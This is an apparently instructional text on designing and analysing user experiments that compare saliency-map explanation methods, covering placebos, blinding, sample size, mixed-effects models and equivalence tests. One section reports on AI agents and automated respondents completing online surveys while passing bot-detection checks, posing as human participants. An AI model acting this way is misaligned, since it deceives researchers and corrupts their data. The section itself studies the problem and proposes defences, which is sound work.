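For the bird experiment, a Grad-CAM map from another photograph makes a good placebo because it has the right texture and colours. This doesn't work for LIME, because its patches follow the outlines of objects in the original photograph and would look obviously misplaced on another. For LIME, the charity could keep the photograph's own patches and shuffle their scores. If the two methods' maps are left looking different, each method needs its own placebo, which brings the experiment to five arms.

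### A placebo experiment with 796 people

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) used random scores as the placebo. Their 796 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, saw two models that predicted the nightly price of Airbnb listings, one trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. Participants had to say which model would be more accurate in the real world. The right answer was the New York model, because all the test listings came from New York.

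Each trial showed both models' predictions and errors for one listing, with a bar chart of the features that mattered most to each model. Dinu and colleagues assigned each person to one of four sources for the bars:

- random numbers, the placebo
- the weights of a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights
- the weights of a lasso regression, a linear model whose penalty can set weights to zero
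- SHAP, an attribution method that estimates each feature's average contribution over the possible orders of adding features

They also assigned people to a "dense" dataset with 19 numeric features or a "sparse" one with eight more. Everyone did ten trials in random order, with between 1 and 19 features on display. The bar charts had the same style in every arm, so participants could not tell the sources apart by their look. The percentages of correct answers were:

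| Data | Random (placebo) | Ridge | Lasso | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 49.5 | 55.1 | 54.1 | 52.6 |
| Sparse | 60.2 | 46.7 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Both | 54.8 | 50.9 | 54.2 | 61.6 |

Guessing between two options should give 50% accuracy, but people shown meaningless bars reached 60.2% on the sparse data. Dinu and colleagues suggest that these people chose the model with the smaller error on the listing in front of them, although the instructions warned against it. This shortcut gave the right answer in five of the ten dense trials and six of the ten sparse ones, close to the observed 49.5% and 60.2%. The researchers add that only a further experiment could confirm this explanation.

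SHAP scored 69.5% on the sparse data, nearly 20 points above guessing but only 9.3 points above the placebo. Ridge scored 13.5 points below the placebo on the same data, but had the highest score of the four on the dense data. An experimenter who tested only one dataset would have gotten a ranking that did not hold on the other.

Two features of the design limit the conclusions. Dinu and colleagues set out to challenge the assumption, among others, that any explanation is better than none, but they had no arm without an explanation. "Worse" in their results therefore means worse than random bars. The arms also differed in the models that people judged, because the ridge and lasso bars are the weights of the models themselves. On the sparse data, the New York and Los Angeles models had test scores of 0.606 and 0.463 in the ridge arm, and 0.648 and 0.286 in the SHAP arm. The wider gap in the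 SHAP arm may have made the better model easier to recognise, whatever the bars showed. On the dense data, the two ridge models scored 0.448 and 0.440, so the model counted as the right answer was hardly better than the other.

### What must stay the same

The charity can avoid the problem with the models because Grad-CAM and LIME can both explain the same trained classifier. It should freeze the classifier before the experiment and use the same photographs, labels and reference pictures in every arm. Both methods should compute their maps for the label the classifier chose. If one method explained the chosen label and the other explained the true species, the arms would reveal different amounts about the correct answer.

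LIME gives different results from run to run, so with only one run per photograph, an unusually good or bad set of maps could decide the comparison. The charity could make five LIME maps for each photograph and show each participant one of them at random, so that the result reflects the method's usual quality.

The colour scale and the amount highlighted are harder to match. A map that highlights half the photograph is more likely to include the bird's beak than one that highlights a tenth. The charity might highlight the top 20% of the area for each method, but LIME scores whole patches, which rarely add up to exactly 20%. Letting LIME's patches set the area for both methods would repeat the problem in Prabhakaran and colleagues' experiment, where the limit always fitted one method's shapes. A fairer rule is to set 20% for every photograph in advance, get as close to it as LIME's patches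 allow, and check that LIME's average area matches Grad-CAM's.

Instructions should have the same length, reading level and number of examples in each arm. They also have to describe the maps correctly, so they can't be identical if one map has smooth colours and the other has cut-out patches.

### When the maps come in different formats

Differences in format caused problems in a survey that Zofia Frackowiak ran for a master's thesis, described in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026). The survey compared three methods, ACE, ProtoPNet and RISE, on photographs of ten familiar animals, such as the elephant, panda and zebra. In the pilot, each method's maps appeared in the format its software produced. The formats differed so much that they confused respondents and made the methods difficult to compare. Frackowiak then redrew all the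 maps in one style, with a coloured outline and clearer highlighting.

In the final survey, respondents saw up to six maps for a photograph, without the method names, and picked up to two as the best. The 148 completed surveys gave ProtoPNet 1,045 points, ACE 763 and RISE 643. Redrawing the maps made these totals more informative about what the maps highlight, but the totals measure only preference. Respondents had also said which parts of each animal they considered important for recognising it, and they tended to choose maps that matched their answers. For example, those who expected a tiger's or zebra's stripes to matter tended to favour ProtoPNet. People may have preferred maps that matched how they recognise an animal themselves, whether or not the network worked that way.

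A common display is arguably unfair because the display is part of the method. Engineers who install LIME get cut-out patches, so volunteers at the charity would see those patches. Redrawing can also misrepresent a method. Grad-CAM's soft edges reasonably indicate that its scores come from a coarse grid, while a sharp outline around the top 20% suggests more precision than the scores have.

A common display for LIME and Grad-CAM should standardise the colours, the transparency and the choice between dimming the background and tinting the foreground. A programmer can change these settings in a few lines of code for either method, so if one method wins because its default palette is easier to see, the sensible response is to give the other method the same palette. The display should keep LIME's patch boundaries and Grad-CAM's coarse grid, because they come from the computation and removing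 them changes the information.

The choice of display also depends on what the charity wants to learn. If it will install one of two packages unchanged, it should test them in their original formats, as Kares and colleagues did. The result will then apply to the packages, but it won't show whether a difference came from the scores or from how they were drawn. If the charity wants to know which scores are more useful, it needs to use the common display.

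With enough participants, it can answer both questions by crossing the methods with the displays:

| | Heatmap over the photograph | Cut-out on a grey background |
|---|---|---|
| **Grad-CAM scores** | Usual format for Grad-CAM | Redrawn |
| **LIME scores** | Redrawn | Usual format for LIME |

If Grad-CAM is ahead in both columns, its advantage doesn't depend on how the maps are drawn. If the heatmaps do better in both rows, the charity should choose the heatmap whichever method it uses. An experiment can also test display alone. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) assigned 90 people to three ways of drawing saliency maps, 30 to each, and gave everyone 60 trials. A small study like this could help the charity choose a common display before the main experiment.

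### Choosing the photographs

A program should draw the photographs at random from those not used to train the classifier. A researcher who picks them by hand may be tempted to choose those with attractive maps. Each photograph should appear equally often in every arm, because some are much harder than others. In the experiment by Dinu and colleagues, differences in difficulty between listings were larger than nearly all the other effects they estimated.

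On 40 photographs drawn at random, a 90% accurate classifier would make about four errors, too few to show how well people spot them. The charity could instead draw 20 photographs that the classifier gets right and 20 that it gets wrong. It should tell participants in all arms that about half the labels are wrong, or they will make different guesses about how suspicious to be.

A balanced set can give a different ranking from ordinary use. Suppose people with Grad-CAM accept 80% of correct labels and reject 60% of wrong ones, while people with LIME accept 90% and reject 46%. On the balanced set, Grad-CAM wins by 70% to 68%. In ordinary use, where nine labels in ten are correct, the totals are

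$$0.9 \times 80 + 0.1 \times 60 = 78\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.9 \times 90 + 0.1 \times 46 = 85.6\%$$

so LIME wins. But a volunteer who accepted every label would score 90% and catch no errors at all, so overall accuracy in ordinary use is not a good measure either. The charity has to report both rates and decide how many correct labels it is willing to have volunteers reject in order to catch one more error. The calculation also assumes that people would be equally suspicious when errors are rare, which they may not be.

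### One method per person or both

Each person uses one method in a between-participant design and all of them in a within-participant design. The within-participant design needs fewer people because it compares each person's scores across methods, such as Grad-CAM and LIME, so differences in ability largely cancel out. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a preregistered study of decision support for chest X-rays, used this design with 85 clinical participants. Each participant judged 20 cases under each of four conditions: the AI's advice alone, with a saliency map, with a written explanation, and with both.

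People change during the experiment, which complicates the comparison. They get faster with practice and then get tired; these changes are called order effects. They can also learn something from one method and use it with the next, which is called carry-over. For example, a participant may discover from LIME that the bird classifier relies on branches in the background, and this knowledge will still help when the maps switch to Grad-CAM.

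The usual remedy for order effects is counterbalancing, in which half the participants start with Grad-CAM and half with LIME. To see what this achieves, let $\tau_G$ and $\tau_L$ be the effects of the two methods, $\pi$ the effect of being in the second half, and $\lambda_G$ and $\lambda_L$ the lasting effects of having used Grad-CAM or LIME first. The average difference between Grad-CAM and LIME in each group is

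$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Grad-CAM first:}\quad & \tau_G - (\tau_L + \pi + \lambda_G)\\
\text{LIME first:}\quad & (\tau_G + \pi + \lambda_L) - \tau_L
\end{aligned}$$

and the average over both groups is

$$\tau_G - \tau_L + \frac{\lambda_L - \lambda_G}{2}$$

Practice and fatigue, $\pi$, cancel out, but carry-over cancels only if it is equal in both directions. If people who start with LIME gain 6 points in the second half from what they learned, and those who start with Grad-CAM gain 2, the experiment makes Grad-CAM look 2 points better than it is. The more instructive method is at a disadvantage because what people learn from it raises their scores with the other method.

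*Fool Me Once?* took two precautions against carry-over. Participants had a three-minute break between conditions, with an optional guided meditation, and the researchers told them repeatedly that each condition involved a different AI model. These reminders should discourage people from applying their opinion of one model to the next, but they don't prevent people from using what they have already learned about reading X-rays.

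Contrast effects are another problem. A Grad-CAM map may look blurred next to a crisp LIME collage, although someone who saw only the Grad-CAM map would find it clear. The effect is strongest when maps appear side by side. In *ShapBPT*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to rank four maps of the same photograph by how much they helped in understanding the model's prediction. Each person ranked the maps for four photographs. The researchers' own method came first in 51% of the 80 rankings, ahead of Grad-CAM with 33% and LIME with 10%. These rankings measure which map people prefer when they can see the alternatives, not how well they would work with one map alone, as a volunteer would.

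*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) used both formats to compare maps from three versions of a model. Sixty-five graduate students first rated 60 maps one at a time, in random order, and then saw the three kinds side by side. This order is sensible because direct comparison can't influence ratings that people have already given. But the students saw all three kinds while rating, so some contrast remained.

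For the bird experiment, it is better to give each person only one method. The maps are supposed to help people learn how the classifier behaves, so carry-over between methods is likely, and adults who know little about birds are easy to recruit. Each person can still judge both correct and wrong labels. If the charity could recruit only 20 ornithologists, it would have to give each of them both methods, in random order and with different photographs for each method. It could then check the result using only the first half of each person's session, which carry-over can't affect, but this check would be imprecise with so few people.

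### Training, comprehension checks and blinding

Participants need to know what a saliency map means before they can use it. Kares and colleagues had everyone read a general text about saliency maps and a text about their group's method, then answer three multiple-choice questions. Participants who made a mistake went back to the texts, and those who made another had to leave the study. The rest did two practice trials before the main ones.

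A comprehension check ensures that people understand the maps, but excluding those who fail can undo the randomisation if they have already been assigned to arms. Suppose the charity assigns 100 people to each method, and 5 fail the questions about Grad-CAM while 25 fail the questions about LIME. The remaining LIME group may then do better only because it has lost its weakest quarter. Excluding these people would also hide a real disadvantage of LIME, that it is harder to learn.

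The charity should therefore run any screening test before random assignment and limit it to general matters, such as reading the instructions and recognising what a heatmap is. Training on a particular method comes after assignment. People who make mistakes during training get the explanation again but stay in the study. The charity should report how many people leave each arm, and the main analysis should include everyone who finishes, whether or not they seemed to understand the maps.

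Participants should not know the names of the methods or which one the researchers favour. Somebody who has read that Grad-CAM is popular may trust it more. The maps can simply be labelled "Explanation" in every arm. Participants have to see their own maps, but they needn't know that other people see different ones. The analyst can also work blind, with the arms coded A, B, C and D until the analysis is final.

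### What to measure besides accuracy

Objective measures include whether a participant judged a label correctly and how long they took. Subjective measures, such as satisfaction, trust or confidence, are what participants report. They matter because volunteers may refuse to use a map they dislike. But they can't replace the objective measures, since *Quality Without Usefulness* found higher confidence without any clear gain in accuracy.

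Trust is especially easy to misread. If Grad-CAM makes people trust both correct and wrong labels more, it has made them worse at the charity's task, even though their higher average trust score would look like an improvement. Asking people how confident they are after each trial is more useful, because the charity can check whether they are more confident when they are right. Questions about the maps in general should come after the last trial so that they don't affect people's answers during the trials. Several questions on the same subject are better than one, because the answer to a single question depends heavily on its wording. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), which compared useful explanations with placebo explanations and no explanation, averaged each person's answers to three similar statements for every measure.

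### Preregistration and exclusions

Before collecting data, researchers can file a preregistration, a dated description of their hypothesis, primary outcome, planned analysis and rules for excluding data. It lets readers distinguish a prediction from an explanation that came later. Kares and colleagues predicted in their preregistration that Guided Backpropagation would do best, because they believed that human perception favours edges over surfaces. They later found the literature on edges more divided than they had thought, and their paper presents open questions instead of the hypothesis. They disclose the change in a footnote, and anyone can compare the paper with the preregistration, which is useful here because Grad-CAM did best instead.

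The charity should also set its exclusion rules before it sees the results, because afterwards it can always find a reason to drop a few participants whose answers are inconvenient. Its rules might exclude people who take part twice, give the same answer in all 40 trials, or fail a catch trial, such as a photograph of a duck labelled "eagle" with an eagle in the reference picture. The same rules should apply in every arm, and the paper should account for every participant. Kares and colleagues started with 175 people and describe seven exclusions. They give their sample size as 168, but their results tables list 166.

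### AI-generated answers in online panels

Most experiments of this kind recruit people through online panels, and some of the answers may now come from language models. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an automated respondent that passed standard quality checks, including logic puzzles and questions designed to expose machines, in 99.8% of 6,000 trials. The simple attention checks researchers have relied on for years therefore don't protect against such a program.

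This result shows what an agent can do, but it does not measure how many agents are in the panels. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish people who get help from a chatbot, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that operate in a panel without human involvement. The last kind would need a credible account history and would have to get past the platform's checks on devices and behaviour, which Westwood did not test. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected this reply, and one of the reply's authors works for the panel company Prolific, but the distinction is sound. A later letter, *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, demonstrates that agents can complete three typical behavioural experiments from a written prompt alone, but its authors concede that the response-time patterns they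 had previously reported were not enough to show that there were bots in their own data from Prolific.

Help from chatbots is better documented, and it varies greatly between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025, with about 50 people on each. They flagged people who copied the questions and pasted in outside text, pasted text once for every open question, or admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin could not confirm that the flagged answers came from a language model, and some Mechanical Turk participants may have admitted to using AI because they were clicking at random. Either way, few of those answers would be usable. Dinu and colleagues recruited on Mechanical Turk in 2020 or earlier, and repeating their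 experiment there today could easily give a different result for this reason alone.

In a randomised experiment, these answers mostly hide a real difference instead of creating a false one. If a share $q$ of participants in each arm answer without regard to the map, then

$$\text{observed difference} = (1 - q) \times \text{true difference}$$

A true difference of 10 points shrinks to 9.2 when $q = 0.08$ and to 1.6 when $q = 0.837$. Hardly any experiment could detect a difference of 1.6 points. The formula fails if people cheat more in one arm than in the other, for instance because confusing maps lead them to use a chatbot.

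Many survey checks depend on written answers, but the bird experiment asks people to click "correct" or "incorrect". A participant could give each photograph to a chatbot and click its answer without pasting anything. The charity can add an open question at the end, such as "How did you decide?", and record whether people paste their answers. Xu and Malkin also found that word choice can suggest chatbot use. When they asked for the shape of a red ball, 80.4% of the people they suspected of using a chatbot wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while most others wrote "round" or "circle".

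Comprehension questions still help identify participants who use AI, but speed is a poor guide. Only 67.4% of suspected AI users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the rest, perhaps because the suspected users clicked through such questions carelessly. They also took longer overall, with a median of about ten minutes against six. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced apparent AI use, but 29.4% of the answers were then useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

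Asking people not to use AI takes little effort and may work. On Prolific, the share of participants suspected of using AI was 8% without such a request and zero with one, although with 50 people in each group this could be chance. The request had a clearer effect on the browser agents that Xu and Malkin tested in February 2026. Claude completed 17 of 30 attempts at the ordinary survey but refused all 30 when the survey asked for human answers. Perplexity's agent completed 7 of 30 and each time ticked an option saying it could not guarantee to avoid AI. Gemini's agent refused every version. People who want to cheat can write more careful prompts, and newer agents may behave differently.

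Video checks are harder to pass. The Survey Data Quality Lab's *Data Quality Hub* describes one in which respondents type four numbers that appear one after another in a short clip. According to *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which cites the study behind the hub, 98% of respondents on Prolific passed a video check, compared with 17% of AI agents in a test with 240 runs. That study, *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (2026) by Celebi, Exley and colleagues, found high-quality data on some platforms but not on others. It recommends running a short preliminary study with many people, then inviting to the main study only those who gave good answers.

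Two-stage recruitment suits the bird experiment because all the screening happens before anyone is assigned to an arm. The charity could put the video check, the general comprehension questions and the request to avoid AI in the preliminary study. The main study would keep the open question and the log of pasted text, and the charity would apply its preregistered rule for suspicious answers without knowing which arm they came from.

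## Sample size and statistical analysis

Two saliency methods applied to the same classifier tend to give people overlapping information, so people's accuracy is likely to differ less between the two methods than between having a map and having none. Suppose, as before, that the charity's participants judge 60% of labels correctly with no map and 66% with Grad-CAM. If they reach 62% with LIME, the charity has to detect a 4-point difference between the two methods, compared with 6 points between Grad-CAM and no map.

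To plan for this, an experimenter chooses two probabilities. The significance level, $\alpha$, is the chance of declaring a difference when none exists, and is usually .05. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and the usual target is .80. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the true difference between two arms is $\delta$, each arm needs about

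$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the two probabilities. With a standard deviation of 12.3 points, the charity would need 66 people per arm to detect a difference of 6 points, 148 for 4 points and about 590 for 2 points. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people. Careless answers add to it: if 8% of participants ignore the maps, the charity needs about 18% more people.

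Most user studies are small. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a 2016 survey by Caine, which found a median of 20 participants in user studies at leading venues such as CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. A quarter of the studies had more than 46 participants. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) cites a review by Peters and colleagues of 220 user studies of explainable AI from 2012 to 2022, which found that most did not justify their sample size.

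### A model of a single answer

The formula above counts people but not photographs. To include both, score each answer as 100 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and write the answer of participant $i$ to photograph $j$ with method $m$ as

$$Y_{ijm} = \mu + \tau_m + P_i + I_j + M_{jm} + \varepsilon_{ijm}$$

- $\mu$ is the overall average, and $\tau_m$ is the effect of the method.
- $P_i$ is how much better or worse than average this participant is.
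- $I_j$ is how easy this photograph is, whichever map comes with it.
- $M_{jm}$ is how much better or worse the method does on this photograph than on photographs in general. LIME might do well on a heron against plain water, where its patches follow the bird's outline, and badly on a wren in a hedge.
- $\varepsilon_{ijm}$ is the residual, which covers everything else, such as a lucky guess.

Suppose each arm has $n$ people, and everyone judges the same $q$ photographs. The charity averages all the answers in each arm and subtracts one average from the other. The overall average $\mu$ cancels, and so does $I_j$, because both arms have the same photographs. With bars for averages, the observed difference between Grad-CAM and LIME is

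$$D = (\tau_G - \tau_L) + (\bar P_G - \bar P_L) + (\bar M_G - \bar M_L) + (\bar\varepsilon_G - \bar\varepsilon_L)$$

The first bracket is what the charity wants to know. The other three are zero on average but add noise. An average of $n$ independent terms, each with variance $\sigma_P^2$, has variance $\sigma_P^2/n$, and the difference between two independent averages has twice that. The same reasoning applies to the $q$ photographs and the $nq$ residuals, so

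$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = \frac{2\sigma_P^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma_M^2}{q} + \frac{2\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{nq}$$

*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives an equivalent expression for this design and expressions for many others. Recruiting more people shrinks the first and last terms toward zero but does not change the middle term, which does not depend on the number of people.

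In a within-participant design, the participant term would cancel too, but the middle term would remain.

### Why more people cannot replace photographs

Suppose $\sigma_P = 10$, $\sigma_M = 10$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon = 45$ points. These are invented values, but they are plausible for right-or-wrong answers with about 63% correct, and they give the standard deviation of 12.3 points used above for a person's score on 40 photographs. The variance becomes

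$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = \frac{200}{n} + \frac{200}{q} + \frac{4050}{nq}$$

With 40 photographs, the middle term is 5, so the standard error (the square root of the variance) is at least 2.24 points. The table shows the chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points when each person judges 40 photographs. These values use a normal approximation, which slightly overstates the chance of detection in the rows with few photographs.

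| People per arm | Photographs in the experiment | Standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 3.3 | 23% |
| 200 | 40 | 2.6 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 2.3 | 41% |
| 200 | 400 | 1.4 | 81% |

With 40 photographs, the 148 people per arm calculated with the simple formula would give 33% power instead of the intended 80%. Even an infinite number of participants would raise the power to only 43%.

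The last row requires no extra work from participants. The charity divides 400 photographs into ten sets of 40, and 20 people in each arm judge each set. To get the 200 photographs with wrong labels that it needs, the charity has to run a 90% accurate classifier on about 2,000 photographs, but this is much easier than finding 800 more people for each arm. Judd and colleagues describe the same remedy for 30 people who give 15 responses each. The experiment has 15 images if everyone sees the same set, 45 if each of three groups sees a different set, and 450 if each person does.

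Simulations of real experiments show the same pattern. In one set of simulations in *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study* (2024), a paper on language production, power stayed below 60% with 20 items, even with 96 participants. Adding items often helped more than adding people. Yet researchers usually keep the number of items small. Judd and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in one field where the average study had 80 participants but only 12 targets for them to respond to.

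Experimenters can also raise power by choosing more uniform photographs, such as clear pictures of perched birds, because the methods' relative performance should then vary less. However, the result applies only to photographs of that kind.

Having few photographs is a worse problem when the analysis doesn't account for it. A common analysis averages each person's answers and compares the two groups of averages with a t-test. Everyone in the Grad-CAM arm sees the same photographs, which may happen to make Grad-CAM look better or worse than it is. This shifts everyone's average together, so it doesn't show up as variation between people, and the test underestimates the uncertainty. If Grad-CAM and LIME were equally good across all bird photographs, the t-test should find a significant difference in 5% of experiments. With the values above and 40 photographs, it would find one in about 15%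 of experiments with 50 people per arm, 35% with 200 and 64% with 1,000.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny had already pointed out this bias in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), where they reanalysed well-known data sets. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that the rate of false positives can rise to 100% as the number of participants grows, so the usual remedy of a larger sample makes the error more likely.

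The t-test is correct if the charity wants to know only about these 40 photographs, because the methods do differ on them and the result counted as a false positive is then a true one. But the charity will use the maps on next year's photographs, so it needs to know whether the methods differ on those too. For the same reason, *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that anyone repeating such an experiment use new stimuli as well as new people.

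### Where 174 participants came from

Kares and colleagues planned their three-arm experiment with G\*Power, a program for power analysis that Faul, Erdfelder and colleagues (2007) describe in *G\*Power 3*. Kares and colleagues report that they needed 174 participants to detect an effect of $f = .175$ with a power of .80 and an $\alpha$ of .05 in a one-way analysis of variance, which tests whether several groups have the same average. The effect size $f$ is the standard deviation of the group averages divided by the standard deviation of scores within a group. By convention, .10 is small, .25 is medium and .40 is large.

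These inputs do not give 174. The power of the test depends on $\lambda = f^2N$, where $N$ is the total number of participants. With three groups, a power of .80 requires a $\lambda$ of about 9.73, so

$$N = \frac{9.73}{.175^2} \approx 318$$

or 106 per group. Another recent study offers a check on the method. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) used G\*Power for sets of three groups with $f = .25$ and arrived at about 53 people per group. That makes 159 people in a set of three, and $159 \times .25^2 = 9.94$, close to the required value.

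The likely explanation for the smaller number is that each participant in Kares and colleagues' study completed 12 trials. If single answers have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two answers from the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $m$ answers has variance

$$\sigma^2 \times \frac{1 + (m-1)\rho}{m}$$

and the required number of participants shrinks by the same factor. With $m = 12$ and $\rho = .5$, the factor is $(1 + 11 \times .5)/12 \approx .54$, and $318 \times .54$ is about 172. A smaller sample also needs a slightly larger $\lambda$, about 9.81. Repeating the calculation with this value gives 173.5, which rounds up to 174 in three equal groups.

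This explanation is an inference, because the paper mentions neither repeated trials nor a correlation when it describes the power analysis. However, the exact match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The size of the effect that $f = .175$ describes depends on whether it refers to single answers or to the 12-trial averages that Kares and colleagues compared. If it refers to single answers, it corresponds to $.175/\sqrt{.54} \approx .238$ for the averages, which is nearly a medium effect. If it was meant to describe the averages, 174 participants would give a power of only about 52%. *Simulation-Based Power Analysis for Factorial Analysis of Variance Designs*, which introduces software for power calculations, warns that Cohen's $f$ does not carry over from one design to another.

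The factor also equals $\rho + (1-\rho)/m$, so it never falls below $\rho$. More trials per person average out lucky guesses but not lasting differences between people.

| Trials per person | Factor when $\rho = .5$ | Factor when $\rho = .05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | .54 | .13 |
| 24 | .52 | .09 |
| 40 | .51 | .07 |

With a correlation of .5, going from 12 trials to 24 would reduce the number of participants needed by only 4%, while nearly doubling the length of a session that took 28 minutes on average. In the bird experiment, answers are only right or wrong, so chance strongly affects each one, and the assumed values imply a correlation of about .05. Adding trials therefore remains useful up to a higher number of trials.

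The best number of trials also depends on the cost of recruiting and training each person. *Power contours* (2019) suggests expressing this cost as a number of trials, $c$, and minimising $N(k + c)$, where $k$ is the number of trials per person, while keeping the power at 80%. If photographs are plentiful, the minimum is at

$$k = \sqrt{c}\;\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon}{\sigma_P}$$

If training each person costs the charity as much as 20 trials, this gives $\sqrt{20} \times 4.5 \approx 20$ photographs per person. The charity would need about a third more people than with 40 photographs each, but would spend about 11% less in total.

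None of this accounts for variation between images. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* points out that standard procedures for power analysis assume that stimuli add no random variation. Kares and colleagues ran 12 trials, each on one class of object drawn at random from the 1,000 in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. If one method's advantage over another varied between classes with a standard deviation of 10 points, the choice of classes alone would add a standard error of $10/\sqrt{12} \approx 2.9$ points. That is almost as much as the largest difference they found between two methods' average errors in estimating accuracy, which was 3.2 points.

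### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model estimates the method's effect and the sources of variation together, using every answer instead of one average per person. The method is a fixed effect because the charity cares specifically about Grad-CAM and LIME. Participants and photographs are random effects because the charity could have used others. That is enough to treat them as random, and *Choosing the correlation structure* notes that they need not be a strict random sample.

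In the notation of the statistical language R, the charity's model is

`correct ~ method + (1 | participant) + (method | photograph)`

The first bracket lets some participants do better than others. The second lets photographs differ in difficulty ($I_j$ in the model above) and lets the difference between the methods vary from one photograph to the next ($M_{jm}$). Leaving "method" out of the second bracket would remove $M_{jm}$ and bring back most of the false positives.

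Since each answer is either right or wrong, the charity should fit a logistic version of the model, which models the odds of a correct answer and keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. *Explanation Navigator* used a generalised mixed-effects model for its accuracy scores. The logistic model produces an odds ratio, which few readers find intuitive, so the charity should convert it into percentage points.

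The software sometimes fails to find a solution, especially when there are too few data to estimate every source of variation. Judd and colleagues advise starting with all the sources the design can estimate and dropping complicated interactions if the fit fails. The charity should not drop the method-by-photograph term just to get a solution, because that term accounts for the main danger. The term is also hard to estimate with too few photographs, which is another reason to use more.

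A mixed model helps only if it includes the right random effects. Kares and colleagues fitted 21 mixed models, one for each combination of seven automatic metrics and three methods, to test whether the metrics were related to people's errors. Each model had a random effect for participants but none for trials. Everyone in an arm saw the same maps, so a metric had only 12 different values in each model, however many people took part. Without a random effect for trials, the models overstate how much evidence hundreds of answers to the same 12 trials provide about a metric.

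### Several comparisons

Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive, and these chances add up. Three arms allow three pairwise comparisons, and four arms allow six. For $k$ independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive when no real differences exist is

$$1 - .95^k$$

which is 14% for three tests, 26% for six and 66% for 21. Comparisons that share an arm are not independent, so the true rate for them is somewhat lower.

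The Bonferroni correction divides .05 by the number of tests, so with three comparisons, each needs a p-value below .0167 to be significant. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives and rejects at least as many null hypotheses. It compares the smallest p-value with .05/3, the next with .05/2 and the last with .05, stopping at the first one that isn't significant. Suppose the charity compares Grad-CAM, LIME and no map with each other, and gets p-values of .004, .02 and .04. Only the first is significant with Bonferroni, while all three are with Holm.

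Kares and colleagues mention no correction for multiple comparisons. Their three comparisons of errors in estimating accuracy had p-values of <.01, .03 and .27. Under Holm's method, the second comparison, between Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, would narrowly miss significance because .03 is above the threshold of .025. It would pass under a milder procedure for exactly three groups, which allows uncorrected comparisons if an overall test shows that the groups differ. The published confidence intervals imply a p-value of about .004 for that test. A finding that depends on the choice between two respectable corrections is fragile, so researchers should specify the correction in their preregistration.

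Correcting for multiple comparisons lowers the power of every test because it sets a stricter threshold. The charity can avoid most of this loss by naming one primary comparison, Grad-CAM against LIME on the share of labels judged correctly, and testing it at the full 5% level. It can then correct the comparisons with the placebo and with no map as a separate group.

### Showing that two methods are equal

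A small experiment will often find no significant difference between two methods even when they differ. With 50 people per arm and 40 photographs, the charity would miss a true difference of 4 points 77% of the time. To claim that the methods are practically equal, it needs an equivalence test.

The charity first chooses a margin $\Delta$, the largest difference it is willing to ignore. Suppose it decides that 3 points would not justify the trouble of switching methods. It then runs two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that Grad-CAM is worse by 3 points or more, and one against the possibility that it is better by 3 points or more:

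$$\frac{D + \Delta}{SE} > 1.645 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\Delta - D}{SE} > 1.645$$

where $SE$ is the standard error of $D$. If both hold, the charity can call the methods equivalent within 3 points at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −3 and 3. No correction for two tests is necessary, because both have to succeed.

Suppose Grad-CAM is ahead by half a point. With 200 people per arm and 400 photographs, the standard error is 1.42, and the two test statistics are $3.5/1.42 = 2.46$ and $2.5/1.42 = 1.76$. Both exceed 1.645, so the methods are equivalent within the margin. With 50 people per arm and 40 photographs, the standard error is 3.32 and the second statistic is 0.75. The 90% interval runs from −5 to 6, so the charity has learned little about which method is better or whether they are equivalent.

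Demonstrating equivalence takes a large sample. Even if the methods were exactly equal, the larger of these two experiments would have only about a 36% chance of passing both tests. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 550 people per arm with 400 photographs.

Researchers have to set the equivalence margin before they see the data, because the conclusion can depend on it. Kares and colleagues, for example, describe their three methods as roughly equal on trust and satisfaction because no difference was significant. On a five-point scale, average trust in the maps differed by only 0.01 between Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, with a 95% interval from −0.36 to 0.33. The corresponding 90% interval is about −0.30 to 0.28. This narrower interval fits within a margin of half a point, which makes the two methods equivalent on this measure, but it extends beyond a margin of a quarter of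 a point, which makes the result inconclusive despite the tiny estimated difference.

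## Why larger objectives are studied by observation

In the bird experiment, each participant can give 40 scored answers in one session. A developer who has to find out why the same classifier fails and repair it may produce only one result in an afternoon. The second half of the rule recommends observation for work like this because, according to Suresh and colleagues, people will probably take different steps with different tools.

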